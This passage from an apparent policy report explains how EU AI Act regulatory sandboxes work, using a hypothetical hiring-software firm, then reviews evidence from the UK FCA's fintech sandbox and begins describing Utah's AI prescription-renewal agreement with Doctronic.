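Most of those requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in products such as medical devices, and AI used for sensitive purposes such as choosing whom to hire. The provider must manage the system's risks, train and test it on suitable data, keep technical documentation, make it accurate and secure, and design it so people can oversee it.

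Quillmark, a hypothetical 15-person company in Utrecht, has written software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for an employer. The Act classifies such software as high-risk. Articles 57 to 61 cover everything Quillmark might do in a sandbox, from its application to join to its exit report.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment gives each member state an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to get at least one national AI sandbox running. Countries may share a sandbox. Some official pages still show the old deadline.

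The duties for hiring tools and other sensitive uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That is four months after the deadline for countries to open their sandboxes, and an authority may take three months to answer an application, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*. If Quillmark's country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and Quillmark applied that day, it might not get an answer until 2 November. It would then have a month to agree a plan, run the tests and fix any problems they revealed. A provider that wants to sell a new product in December 2027 would be wise to prepare without the sandbox, unless its country opens one early.

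The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up its own sandbox. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its sandbox would take only systems it supervises, mainly those built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If Google built a hiring tool on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise it. Quillmark built its software on another company's model, so it belongs in a national sandbox. Small and medium-sized firms would get priority in the AI Office's sandbox, but this may not help many of them, because few train a general-purpose model or run a very large platform.

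The Commission adopted the final detailed rules for all these sandboxes on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, after releasing a draft in December 2025 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation*, 2025). The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal the next day, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces its preamble. A preamble explains how to read the articles but isn't binding by itself.

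### Quillmark applies

Any provider covered by the Act may apply if it meets the conditions. The preamble describes what an authority should look for in applicants: a real regulatory or practical difficulty, a chance for the authority to learn something useful about the sector, a benefit to the public, a reasonably mature proposal and an innovative system. The authority may also consider how many projects its staff can handle, and may focus on particular sectors from time to time.

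Software that ranks job applications is not new, and the FCA might have turned Quillmark away for that reason, as it would Brightpurse and its budgeting app. Under the EU rules, however, a system can also count as innovative because it complies with the law or protects people's rights in a new way. Suppose Quillmark's software gives the employer a checkable reason for each ranking, and the company doesn't know whether those reasons satisfy the Act's transparency rules. Quillmark then has both a new feature and a legal question that other firms would like answered.

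Small firms take part free of charge but may have to pay exceptional costs, which the authority must tell them about beforehand. The authority may charge larger companies the actual cost of its services. Rejected applicants are entitled to reasons and can appeal, which is more than the FCA offers firms that fail its first assessment.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, commented on the draft on 6 March 2026. Among other things, it objected to the criterion of a project's "economic viability", warning that authorities might find this complex or even impossible to assess and noting that the AI Act doesn't mention it. The final preamble's description of selection refers to maturity and competitiveness but not to economic viability. This is an improvement, because data protection and market surveillance officials have no particular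 skill in judging which businesses will succeed.

### The sandbox plan

Once admitted, Quillmark agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, an annotated copy of the law, the plan describes the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. The project's length has to suit its complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. The Act doesn't set a fixed length.

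The amount of testing in a sandbox can vary greatly. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) divides a firm's path through a sandbox into 29 activities, from guidance before the application to monitoring after the exit. It distinguishes a "core" version, in which the authority gives legal guidance, from an "extended" one that adds technical tests of accuracy, bias and security. The law doesn't create two kinds of sandbox, but the distinction is useful because a firm in the core version could leave with a clear answer to its legal question and no new evidence about how its product behaves.

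Quillmark wants the extended version because it worries that its software underrates older candidates. Suppose the software shortlists 30% of applicants under 50 and only 20% of equally qualified applicants over 50. If the plan calls for 100 past applications from each group, an ordinary statistical test will detect that gap only about 37% of the time. With 1,000 from each group, it will almost always detect it. The Act doesn't specify a sample size, so whether the sandbox finds the problem depends heavily on the number Quillmark and the authority write into the plan.

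### Using real people's data

Past job applications are personal data that people submitted to get a job, so testing software on them is a different use. Article 59 of the Act lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in listed fields such as health, the environment, transport safety and public services. A public employment service might qualify with its own matching tool, but Quillmark almost certainly wouldn't, because it sells to supermarkets and banks.

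Even a project that qualifies must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. It must keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment and delete them afterwards. Use of the data also must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). An employment service could therefore use last year's applications to test whether its tool ranks people fairly, but could not use the result to contact or reject any of the applicants.

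Quillmark has to find its legal basis for processing personal data in ordinary data protection law. To reduce legal uncertainty and differences between national sandboxes, the EDPS asked the Commission to state in the preamble that sandbox projects still need a valid legal basis. The final preamble omits this statement but provides for data protection authorities to supervise projects that involve personal data. A small firm could easily assume that admission to a sandbox gives it a legal basis.

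The Omnibus helps Quillmark in one respect, by making it easier to check for bias. These checks sometimes require sensitive information, such as candidates' ethnicity or disabilities, that data protection law generally bars providers from using. The amended Act lets providers use it, inside or outside a sandbox, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and subject to strict safeguards.

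### Fines, damages and stopping a test

While testing, Quillmark discovers that its software marks down people with gaps in their employment, most of whom are women who took time off to raise children. Under Article 57, Quillmark must mitigate any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it can remove the effect by retraining the software, the project continues. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or Quillmark's participation, and must inform the AI Office if it does.

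The EDPS found that the draft rules used "suspension" and "termination" inconsistently with the Act, and asked the Commission to make clear that authorities must report temporary suspensions too. It also noted that an authority could stop a project over fundamental rights, but there was no explicit guidance on consulting the bodies that specialize in them. Under the preamble to the final rules, authorities supervising fundamental rights should be associated, as appropriate, with projects that raise issues in their field.

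Article 57(12), which the Omnibus left unchanged, keeps participants liable under EU and national liability law for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. It also bars authorities from imposing administrative fines for infringements of the AI Act if the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. For any other law, the protection from fines applies only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on how to comply.

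| Quillmark's situation | Result |
|---|---|
| It infringes the AI Act while keeping to the plan and terms and following guidance in good faith | No administrative fine |
| It infringes the AI Act through a test that the plan doesn't include | A fine is possible |
| It infringes data protection law after the data protection authority actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance | No administrative fine under that law |
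| It infringes a discrimination law whose authority took no part | A fine is possible if that law provides for one |
| The experiment damages a third party | Quillmark is liable under the ordinary rules, even if it did everything the authority asked |

This protection is narrow. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so there is little to fine a participant for until it starts a live trial. For most breaches by a provider, the maximum fine for a small firm is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. If Quillmark has a turnover of €1 million, the most it could save is €30,000. A lawsuit by 200 rejected candidates could easily cost more, and the sandbox doesn't protect against lawsuits.

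### Testing on real applicants

The Act's term for a live trial is "testing in real-world conditions". A provider can run such a trial inside a sandbox or, under Article 60, outside one. Quillmark finds a supermarket chain willing to use its software to help fill 20 warehouse jobs.

To test outside a sandbox, Quillmark must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale comply with the law. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An overworked authority could therefore approve a test on job seekers without reading the plan. In Pennyworth's case, the regulator's delay had the opposite effect and kept the restrictions in place.

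Inside a sandbox, the authority has to agree the terms and safeguards with each participant. Since the Omnibus, the testing plan has been part of the sandbox plan, so a firm writes and negotiates one document instead of two.

Prighter's *Chapter 6* reproduces the original text of the conditions for such tests, and the Omnibus didn't change the ones that matter most to Quillmark. A test may last only as long as it needs to, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why. Under Article 76, an authority that supervises a test in a sandbox checks the Article 60 conditions but may set aside the time limit and the condition that protects people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. It seems strange to make that protection optional.

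Under Article 61, the candidates must give informed consent before they take part. They have to know what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or facing any disadvantage, and can ask for their data to be deleted. Some law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement.

An applicant who badly wants a job may not feel free to refuse consent. Quillmark could reduce the pressure by collecting the answers itself and not telling the supermarket who refused. Refusals can also distort the results. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 600 agree to take part. If most of the other 400 are over 50, Quillmark will learn least about the group it was worried about.

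Quillmark and the supermarket must also oversee the test effectively, through people with the training and authority to do so. It must be possible to reverse and disregard the software's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

That last condition, that decisions can be reversed, is hard to meet. Suppose the software ranks a candidate 180th, and the supermarket rejects them on Monday and fills the last of the 20 jobs on Wednesday. If the candidate asks for a review on Friday, a recruiter can agree that the ranking was wrong but can no longer offer the job. To keep decisions reversible, the supermarket would have to delay its offers until candidates have had time to object, or have a recruiter read every application before it rejects anyone.

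The Omnibus widened the use of live trials outside sandboxes. Article 60 previously covered only the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, but now also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. For AI in cars, aircraft and some other kinds of transport, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests under its own framework. That framework must include the conditions on duration, consent and oversight, but the Omnibus leaves out the one on reversing decisions, probably because braking can't be undone once a car has stopped. The Act therefore doesn't require reversibility for some of the systems that could hurt people most, although it does for Quillmark's rankings.

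### What the exit report is worth

When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what Quillmark did, the results and what was learned. If Quillmark asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities completed successfully.

Quillmark may use both documents to help show that its software complies. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (outside organizations that check some products before sale) must take them "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*).

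Under Article 43, though, the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body, so there is no outside assessment for the exit report to speed up. Quillmark can put the report in its technical documentation and use it to decide whether to sign the declaration. The report will be more useful later if a market surveillance authority asks why Quillmark thought its software was fair. A company whose AI medical device must go through a notified body has more to gain, because the report could save it from repeating some of the work.

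The exit report is not an approval. Europalov quotes the preamble of the new rules, under which neither taking part nor leaving counts as permission to put the system on the market, and leaving doesn't bring a "presumption of conformity". A provider gets that presumption by following a harmonised standard, an official technical specification for meeting the law's requirements. Authorities then assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. With only an exit report, Quillmark has some evidence in its favour but still has to show that its system meets the requirements.

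This limit is sensible because the authority saw only the version of the software that Quillmark tested, on the questions in the plan. If Quillmark replaces the underlying model a week after leaving the sandbox, the report no longer describes its current product. A binding approval would also require the authority to certify a product that it had spent months helping to improve.

Other firms may never see the exit report. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, the public can read it only if the provider and the authority both explicitly agree, and even the Commission needs the provider's agreement. The EDPS noticed that the draft rules had two provisions on publishing exit reports or their key findings, and asked whether the second was meant for cases where the participant refuses to publish the report. Publishing the key findings even then would be a good compromise. Quillmark could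 keep its code and customers confidential, while other makers of hiring software would learn that gaps in employment can cause problems.

### Spain's 12 systems and the other 26 countries

In Ahern's 2025 survey, Spain's was the only national sandbox running under the Act. Marcelin reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, that it opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 the Spanish authority, AESIA, used this experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act, so firms outside the sandbox have already benefited from it.

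Marcelin gives Ahern's count of the other countries as follows.

| Stage in 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | 1 |
| Actively setting one up | 5 |
| Intention declared | 4 |
| No plans communicated | 16 |

These add up to 26, so the summary is missing one of the EU's 27 members. Ahern collected the data about 18 months ago, in June 2025, when the deadline was still August 2026. The table is better evidence of how slowly countries started than of where they stand now. The Act requires the AI Office to keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should eventually replace counts like this one.

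Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has since simulated a sandbox with the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner. The simulation began in May 2025, and the regulator issued the final report in March 2026. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the exercise followed two medical AI projects and produced a guide to the high-risk requirements for AI medical devices. The same page describes EUSAiR, an EU-funded project with room for 90 pilot cases, in real or simulated environments, between October 2025 and June 2026.

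Exit reports are supposed to shorten the compulsory assessment of high-risk systems, but it isn't yet known whether they do. The duties for these systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no provider has had to go through the assessment.

### Ahern's three difficulties

Ahern expects trouble with capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers.

Capacity is a problem because the Act covers so many fields. The FCA's staff deal only with finance, while an AI authority might have to advise both Quillmark on age discrimination and the maker of a medical scanner. Ahern adds that authorities have to combine the roles of promoter, guide, supervisor and enforcer. FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, suggested in a 2025 white paper that market surveillance authorities might be better suited to running sandboxes than the bodies that designate outside assessors, because a sandbox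 mostly consists of advice on compliance. These authorities probably would give better advice, but Quillmark would have to reveal its software's faults to an authority that could later investigate it.

Coordination is difficult because 27 countries may interpret the same law differently. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which firms pick the country that suits them best, and Marcelin worries that providers will choose the less stringent sandboxes. Firms have a reason to do this because the Act gives participation in one country's sandbox the same legal effects in all the others. Suppose one authority would accept a plan with 100 applications from each age group, and another would insist on 1,000. Quillmark would have a better than even chance of leaving the first sandbox without anyone noticing the age gap, and its exit report would carry the same legal weight as one from the second.

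The new rules should help somewhat, since they give all authorities common selection criteria and templates. But requiring a section on test methods doesn't ensure that the tests are good. The best protection against arbitrage may be that the exit report is not an approval. If it were, a lax country could open the whole EU market to a bad product. A market surveillance authority elsewhere has to consider the report favourably but can still find that the software breaks the law.

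Ahern's third difficulty is that this modest status makes the sandbox less attractive. Participation is voluntary, and a provider can instead follow harmonised standards and go straight to the conformity assessment. Ahern lists several reasons a firm might prefer this route, including confidentiality, the sandbox's lack of a presumption of conformity and its inability to relax rules.

Sources disagree about whether authorities can relax the rules. Buscemi and colleagues write that authorities may grant temporary derogations, for instance from documentation or logging duties, provided that fundamental rights aren't at risk. FARI notes that the Act doesn't explicitly allow derogations and that the flexibility comes from the limit on fines. Ahern and FARI seem more likely to be right. Under the Act, authorities must use whatever discretion the law gives them to support innovation, but Article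 57 contains no power to waive a requirement, and Buscemi and colleagues describe their reading as provisional.

For now, a small firm with a difficult legal question still has a decent reason to apply. The Omnibus mentions that the harmonised standards are late. Until they arrive, Quillmark can't get a presumption of conformity by following them, so free advice from an authority is more valuable. Once good standards exist, I expect the sandbox to appeal mainly to firms whose products the standards don't fit.

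### The Council's recommendation

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on a recommendation setting out common principles for regulatory sandboxes in every field. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), it encourages countries to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, confidentiality and an exit strategy for bringing a tested product to market. It also calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, and for sandboxes that work across borders.

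Unlike the AI Act's sandboxes, those in the recommendation may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko, writing about the Commission's proposal in October, saw it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. But a recommendation is not binding and can't override the AI Act. For example, a country could exempt Quillmark from a national rule on recruitment agencies, but would still have to hold it to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

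### What the scheme grades

The sandbox brings Quillmark closer to being ready for sale, which is different from giving it more autonomy. The Act defines an AI system as one that can operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but Articles 57 to 61 don't rank those levels or set requirements for moving to a higher one.

A sandbox plan could still include such steps. For the first two months, a recruiter might read every application alongside the software's ranking. If the results were good, the software could invite the top 10% of candidates to interview without a recruiter approving each invitation. The conditions for live trials would allow this, since they require oversight and reversible decisions but not advance approval of each decision. A mistaken invitation is also easier to correct than a mistaken rejection. Data protection law would restrict the next step, because it limits fully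 automated decisions that significantly affect people.

The problem arises when Quillmark leaves the sandbox, because the authority can report that the invitations went well but has no licence that it could widen. Quillmark decides what its software is for, carries out its own conformity assessment for that purpose and signs the declaration. If it later wants the software to reject candidates too, the change may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. Quillmark would carry out that assessment as well, and the authority would not have to decide beforehand whether the software had performed well enough to be given the extra power.

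## What studies of financial sandboxes have measured

The EU's AI sandboxes are too new to have results, but financial sandboxes have run for ten years. The FCA has published figures on the firms in its sandbox, and economists have compared those firms with others. Most of this work measures the firms' business performance, and very little covers what happened to their customers.

### The FCA's figures and what each one counts

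The three success rates in the FCA's 2017 report on its first cohort are easy to misread because they aren't all percentages of the same group of firms. The last column below gives estimates as a share of the 24 firms the FCA accepted.

| Result | Share reported | Share of which firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed testing | 75% | All firms accepted | 18 of 24 |
| Continuing towards a wider launch | About 90% | Firms that completed testing | 16 of 18 |
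| Received investment during or after the test | At least 40% | Firms that completed testing | 8 of 18 |

About two-thirds of the accepted firms were heading for a wider launch, and about a third had received investment. The 90% launch rate and the higher investment rate leave out firms that never finished, which probably had the most trouble.

None of these figures shows that the sandbox caused the result, because some of the firms would have launched and found investors without it. A trial from the same cohort shows how much a comparison group can matter. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app that used automated rules to help customers save. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reports that customers who used the rules saved around 30% more than in the same month a year earlier, but only around 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. If both groups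 started from the same level, the customers without the app also raised their saving by about 8%.

For the sandbox itself, the FCA had only a weaker comparison, between the survival of firms it admitted and firms it rejected. About two years after the first cohort, 76% of the cohort's firms were still active in the UK, against 57% of the rejected applicants. (No whole number of firms out of 24 gives 76%, so the FCA must have counted slightly differently.) With groups this small, a gap that wide would appear by chance roughly one time in seven even if neither the sandbox nor the selection made a difference. The FCA also chose which firms to admit, so those firms may have been more likely to survive from the start. It acknowledged that it couldn't know how they would have done without its support.

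Later figures suggest that many accepted firms never test. In a report marking ten years of its innovation services, the FCA gave, for several fields, the share of accepted sandbox firms that went on to test. It was 67% in financial inclusion and 60% among firms that make compliance software, but only 44% in wholesale finance, 36% in retail lending (about 13 of 35 firms) and 25% in fund tokenisation, which usually means recording shares in a fund on a blockchain. The fields overlap, so these rates can't be averaged into an overall one. Dropping out doesn't always mean that the business failed. TrustElevate, which verifies children's ages, submitted a test plan but never ran the test, and it was still trading when the FCA wrote the report.

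*Scaleup programmes*, the ScaleUp Institute's directory of schemes for growing British companies, reports more recently that 60% of firms that completed testing have made "positive progress". This can mean funding, a partnership, a product launch or industry recognition, so a firm could apparently qualify by winning an award. The FCA's 2026 report on its innovation services gives application numbers and some case studies, but no rates of completion, survival or customer harm.

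### Cornelli and colleagues on money raised

The best-known statistical study is by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and one at Paris Nanterre University. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) asked whether firms raise more money after entering the FCA's sandbox, using records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019. After excluding large firms and those with missing details, they were left with 56 of the 118 firms that the FCA had accepted by then.

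Their main comparison is between firms that had already entered the sandbox and firms that entered in later cohorts. The first cohort entered in November 2016 and the fifth in April 2019, which gave the economists more than two years in which to compare the two groups. All of these firms eventually passed the FCA's selection, which removes much of the problem of comparing chosen firms with rejected ones. The economists compared changes in the amount raised instead of levels. For example, if early entrants raised £300,000 more than before and later entrants raised £100,000 more over the same months, the economists would attribute the £200,000 difference to the sandbox.

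A second comparison was between 54 sandbox firms and 158 similar firms that never entered the sandbox. The firms were matched on age, industry, location, stage of business and the chief executive's gender.

In both comparisons, the increase in money raised was about 15%. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, against an average of about 6%, so about nine in 100 such firms would raise money in a quarter instead of six. The FCA's ten-year report describes this as sandbox firms being 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers, which is correct but makes the increase sound larger.

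Fundraising had already risen in the first quarter after firms entered the sandbox, and the effect faded after about two years. An FCA test lasted six months, so some of the extra money came in before the test could have finished. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors take admission as a sign that the FCA thinks well of the firm. As evidence, they cite larger effects for small and young firms, which investors know least about, and an increase in first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executives had a background in law gained less, which suggests that firms also benefited from the case officer's help with the rules.

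The main threat to these findings is that firms choose when to apply. Suppose Pennyworth, the invented robo-advice firm, finishes its software in the spring. Having a working product makes it ready for the sandbox and also more attractive to investors. If it enters the sandbox in June and raises money in August, the estimated effect of the sandbox would include money that the finished software might have brought in anyway. Cornelli and colleagues checked for this kind of problem and found few systematic differences between firms in different cohorts, and no sign that firms about to enter were already raising more. These checks make the problem less likely, but they can't rule out that products became ready at about the time the firms entered.

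The 15% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the unit used to measure funding. In most quarters most firms raise nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logs. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, its logged amount rises by 0.69 if funding is measured in millions of dollars and by 13.8 if it is measured in dollars. The economists reached similar conclusions with methods that handle zeros differently, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its exact size. Their estimate that a firm gains about $700,000 is 15% of the average deal, and a few very large deals probably raise that average.

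The result may not hold in today's market either. The FCA's 2026 report found that firms aged six to 20 years received the most capital in 2025, while firms under five received a smaller share. A certificate may help a start-up less when investors mostly back older companies.

### Hellmann and colleagues on picking winners

The Oxford economists Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan got a different answer in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022). They separated two explanations for why sandbox firms might do well. The FCA may pick better firms, which they call screening, or firms may improve after entering, which they call momentum.

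The economists paired each sandbox start-up with an outside firm from the same industry and founding year, which gave them 46 pairs with annual accounts and 38 with fundraising records. The sandbox firms were larger, with an average of 22 employees against 11, and they raised money in 17% of quarters against 13%. But their rate fell from about 20% of quarters before entry to 16% afterwards. After allowing for age, location, industry and date, the economists found no significant change following entry. They concluded that the sandbox screens firms more than it helps them.

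The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues found no significant change, but that doesn't rule one out, especially with 38 pairs. Their estimates are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight percentage points in a firm's chance of raising money in a quarter to a rise of about six. That range includes the three-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. When Hellmann and colleagues looked only at sandbox firms, they found weak evidence that staff numbers grew after entry.

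Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the statistical models. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, location and chief executive, while Hellmann and colleagues adjusted only for age and location. The choice of comparison firms may matter too. Hellmann and colleagues took theirs from a database of high-growth companies, which a company can enter by receiving an equity investment. Start-ups that never found an investor were therefore less likely to be in the comparison group, which makes the comparison a demanding one for sandbox firms.

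If the Oxford economists are right about screening, the FCA is good at choosing larger firms that are better at raising money, which is a different skill from choosing firms whose products are safe.

### Survival, rivals, licences and rules

The journal version of the first study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), reports that entering the sandbox also had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting. During the pandemic, eMarketer's *More than one fifth of fintechs in the UK regulators sandbox have collapsed* drew attention to the failures. Both can be true, since sandbox firms can survive more often than their peers even if more than a fifth of them fail.

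Survival is a poor measure of safety because a firm can stay in business for years by selling unsuitable products, or close for lack of customers without having harmed anyone.

Hellmann and colleagues have the most encouraging evidence on competition. They counted new high-growth companies in 23 industries, excluding any that entered the sandbox. When one more firm from an industry entered, the number of these new companies in that industry was roughly 10% higher two quarters later. There was no significant increase in the year before, which counts against the idea that the FCA was simply admitting firms from industries that were already growing. One plausible reason is imitation, because once the FCA has accepted one firm's approach, others know that it is likely to accept a similar one.

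The evidence on rivals' fundraising is less consistent. More rivals raised money four quarters after a sandbox firm entered, but the estimate for the quarter before that is almost zero. More entry doesn't guarantee lower prices or better products, and the FCA said in 2019 that it couldn't quantify its effect on competition.

Comparisons between countries are harder still. Goo and Heo (2020) compared nine countries and found that investment in financial-technology ventures rose after regulators introduced a sandbox. But governments may choose to open a sandbox when the industry is already growing. For example, Cornelli and colleagues report that the UK's share of the world's funding for such start-ups rose from under 15% in 2010–2014 to over 20% in 2015–2019. The second period began more than a year before the UK's sandbox opened, so the sandbox may not explain the increase.

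The FCA reported in 2019 that insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox waited about 60% as long as standard applicants for an authorization decision. The wait was measured from the date of application, so it leaves out the weeks of help the firms had already received. If a standard application took 25 weeks and a sandbox application took 15 weeks after eight weeks of help, the sandbox would save two weeks, not ten. Sandbox firms also often applied for a restricted licence, which gives the FCA less to assess. The FCA warned that the samples were small and the firms not really comparable.

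None of these studies measures how often sandboxes lead to better rules, but there are examples. The body that runs open banking in the UK used the sandbox to test a service that lets customers approve a series of payments once, rather than approving each one. It developed consumer protection guidelines from the trial, and the nine biggest banking groups later had to make the changes needed to offer one use of the service, moving money between a customer's own accounts. Guidelines developed this way can protect people who never took part in the trial, although these might have been written without the sandbox.

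### Harm to customers

None of the studies above measures harm to customers during or after a trial. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumer welfare or financial stability. No published study appears to compare complaints, compensation or rule violations between sandbox graduates and firms authorized in the ordinary way.

In 2019 the FCA said that its support might lead firms to behave better, for instance by treating customers fairly, but that it didn't have enough evidence to claim this. It said it might start to monitor complaints, breaches of conduct rules and business failures among the firms it had supported, but its 2026 report has no figures on these.

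The closest thing to a safety check was a review of two firms that had received help from the FCA's Advice Unit, which gives feedback to firms developing automated advice. FCA staff examined a sample of the recommendations the firms' software had made to customers. They were mostly satisfied, but found that the firms could improve how they disclosed costs and explain more clearly why the advice was suitable. This is the right kind of evidence, because people outside the firms looked at what customers had received. But the review covered only two firms and had no comparison group, and the FCA didn't say whether either firm had been through the sandbox.

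The FCA probably has more evidence than it has published, since every firm writes a final report after its test. In one recent trial, Count Finance examined the accuracy and reliability of fully automated financial advice. In its case study, the FCA says the trial helped the firm refine its approach and helped the FCA explore the risks, but it doesn't give an error rate.

Harm would be difficult to study even with all the data. Suppose 10% of ordinary firms cause a serious problem for customers within three years, compared with 5% of sandbox graduates. A researcher would need about 430 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The FCA had accepted 172 firms into its sandbox by the end of 2023, and many of those never ran a test. Counting customers instead of firms would help less than it seems to, because one faulty product can harm all of a firm's customers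 at once.

Close supervision would also distort the comparison. A sandbox firm has a case officer who looks at its results, so the FCA is more likely to notice its mistakes. Sandbox firms could then have more recorded breaches than ordinary firms even if they caused less harm. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the same reviewers check a random sample of cases from both groups without knowing which firms had been in the sandbox.

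### Why funding can't stand in for safety

Suppose 100 products enter a sandbox, and 20 of them are unsafe, meaning they would seriously harm customers if sold widely. A careless regulator passes 90% of both the safe and the unsafe products. Of the 90 that pass, 18 are unsafe, the same 20% as at the start, so passing the trial doesn't indicate that a product is any safer. A careful regulator also passes 72 of the 80 safe products but only two of the unsafe ones, so fewer than 3% of the products it passes are unsafe.

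A study of fundraising might not show a difference between the two sandboxes. The quick rise in funding suggests that investors respond to the regulator's decision to admit a firm. If so, firms in both sandboxes could raise 15% more funding.

Funding is some evidence that a product is safe if its harms would appear quickly and the firm would have to pay for them. Investors lose money when a firm pays fines and compensation, so they have a reason to avoid dangerous products, and they may know things that the regulator doesn't. Funding is much weaker evidence when the harm falls on outsiders or appears after the investors have sold their shares. A product can also be safe and still attract no money because few people want it.

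The financial studies don't estimate how often trials stop unsafe products or how often they pass safe ones. An authority needs to know both rates for its own trials of AI systems before it lets a system act without a person's approval. The first rate is especially hard to learn from experience, because a product that fails its trial usually doesn't go on sale, so nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm.

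A regulator could still estimate that rate by planting faults, much as it could use bad recommendations to test whether Pennyworth's adviser is still paying attention. It would plant the faults in copies of the software and put those copies through the planned checks with made-up customers. If the reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted faults, the regulator would know that the checks miss about two in five faults of that kind, and it could improve them before any real saver took part.

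## Utah's phased trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. Doctors check its decisions, and the state has published a plan to reduce these checks in stages. Utah has also published how often the doctors agree with the system, which is closer to a measure of safety than the funding figures in the studies of financial sandboxes.

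### Setting a rule aside for one company

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which waives or adjusts particular state rules for one company and one product for a limited time. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For health products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Utah therefore avoids a problem with the proposed SANDBOX Act, under which a White House office could overrule the agency that wrote the rule.

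The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for applicants in health care. A company first writes a proposal of two to 10 pages, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside clinical and technical experts review. It also demonstrates the product to the Office, ideally with a version that officials can try to break. The Office publishes the signed agreement and the longer proposal, except for trade secrets, which is far more than the FCA publishes about its trials.

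JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two agreements that came before Doctronic's, one with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and one with Dentacor, whose product helps diagnose dental conditions. Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

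### What Doctronic may do

The published contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although titled a draft, it was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. Its 12-month term began then, more than two months before the January launch.

Under the agreement, the AI system may authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's existing prescription, which ordinarily requires a licensed professional. The Division promises not to treat this as unlawful practice. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, as long as the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient. The system is also exempt from some telehealth duties, including keeping medical records and making them available to patients.

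Privacy law and patients' right to sue stay in force, as does federal law, which Utah can't waive. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law, like state law, technically doesn't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, although the agency didn't sign the agreement.

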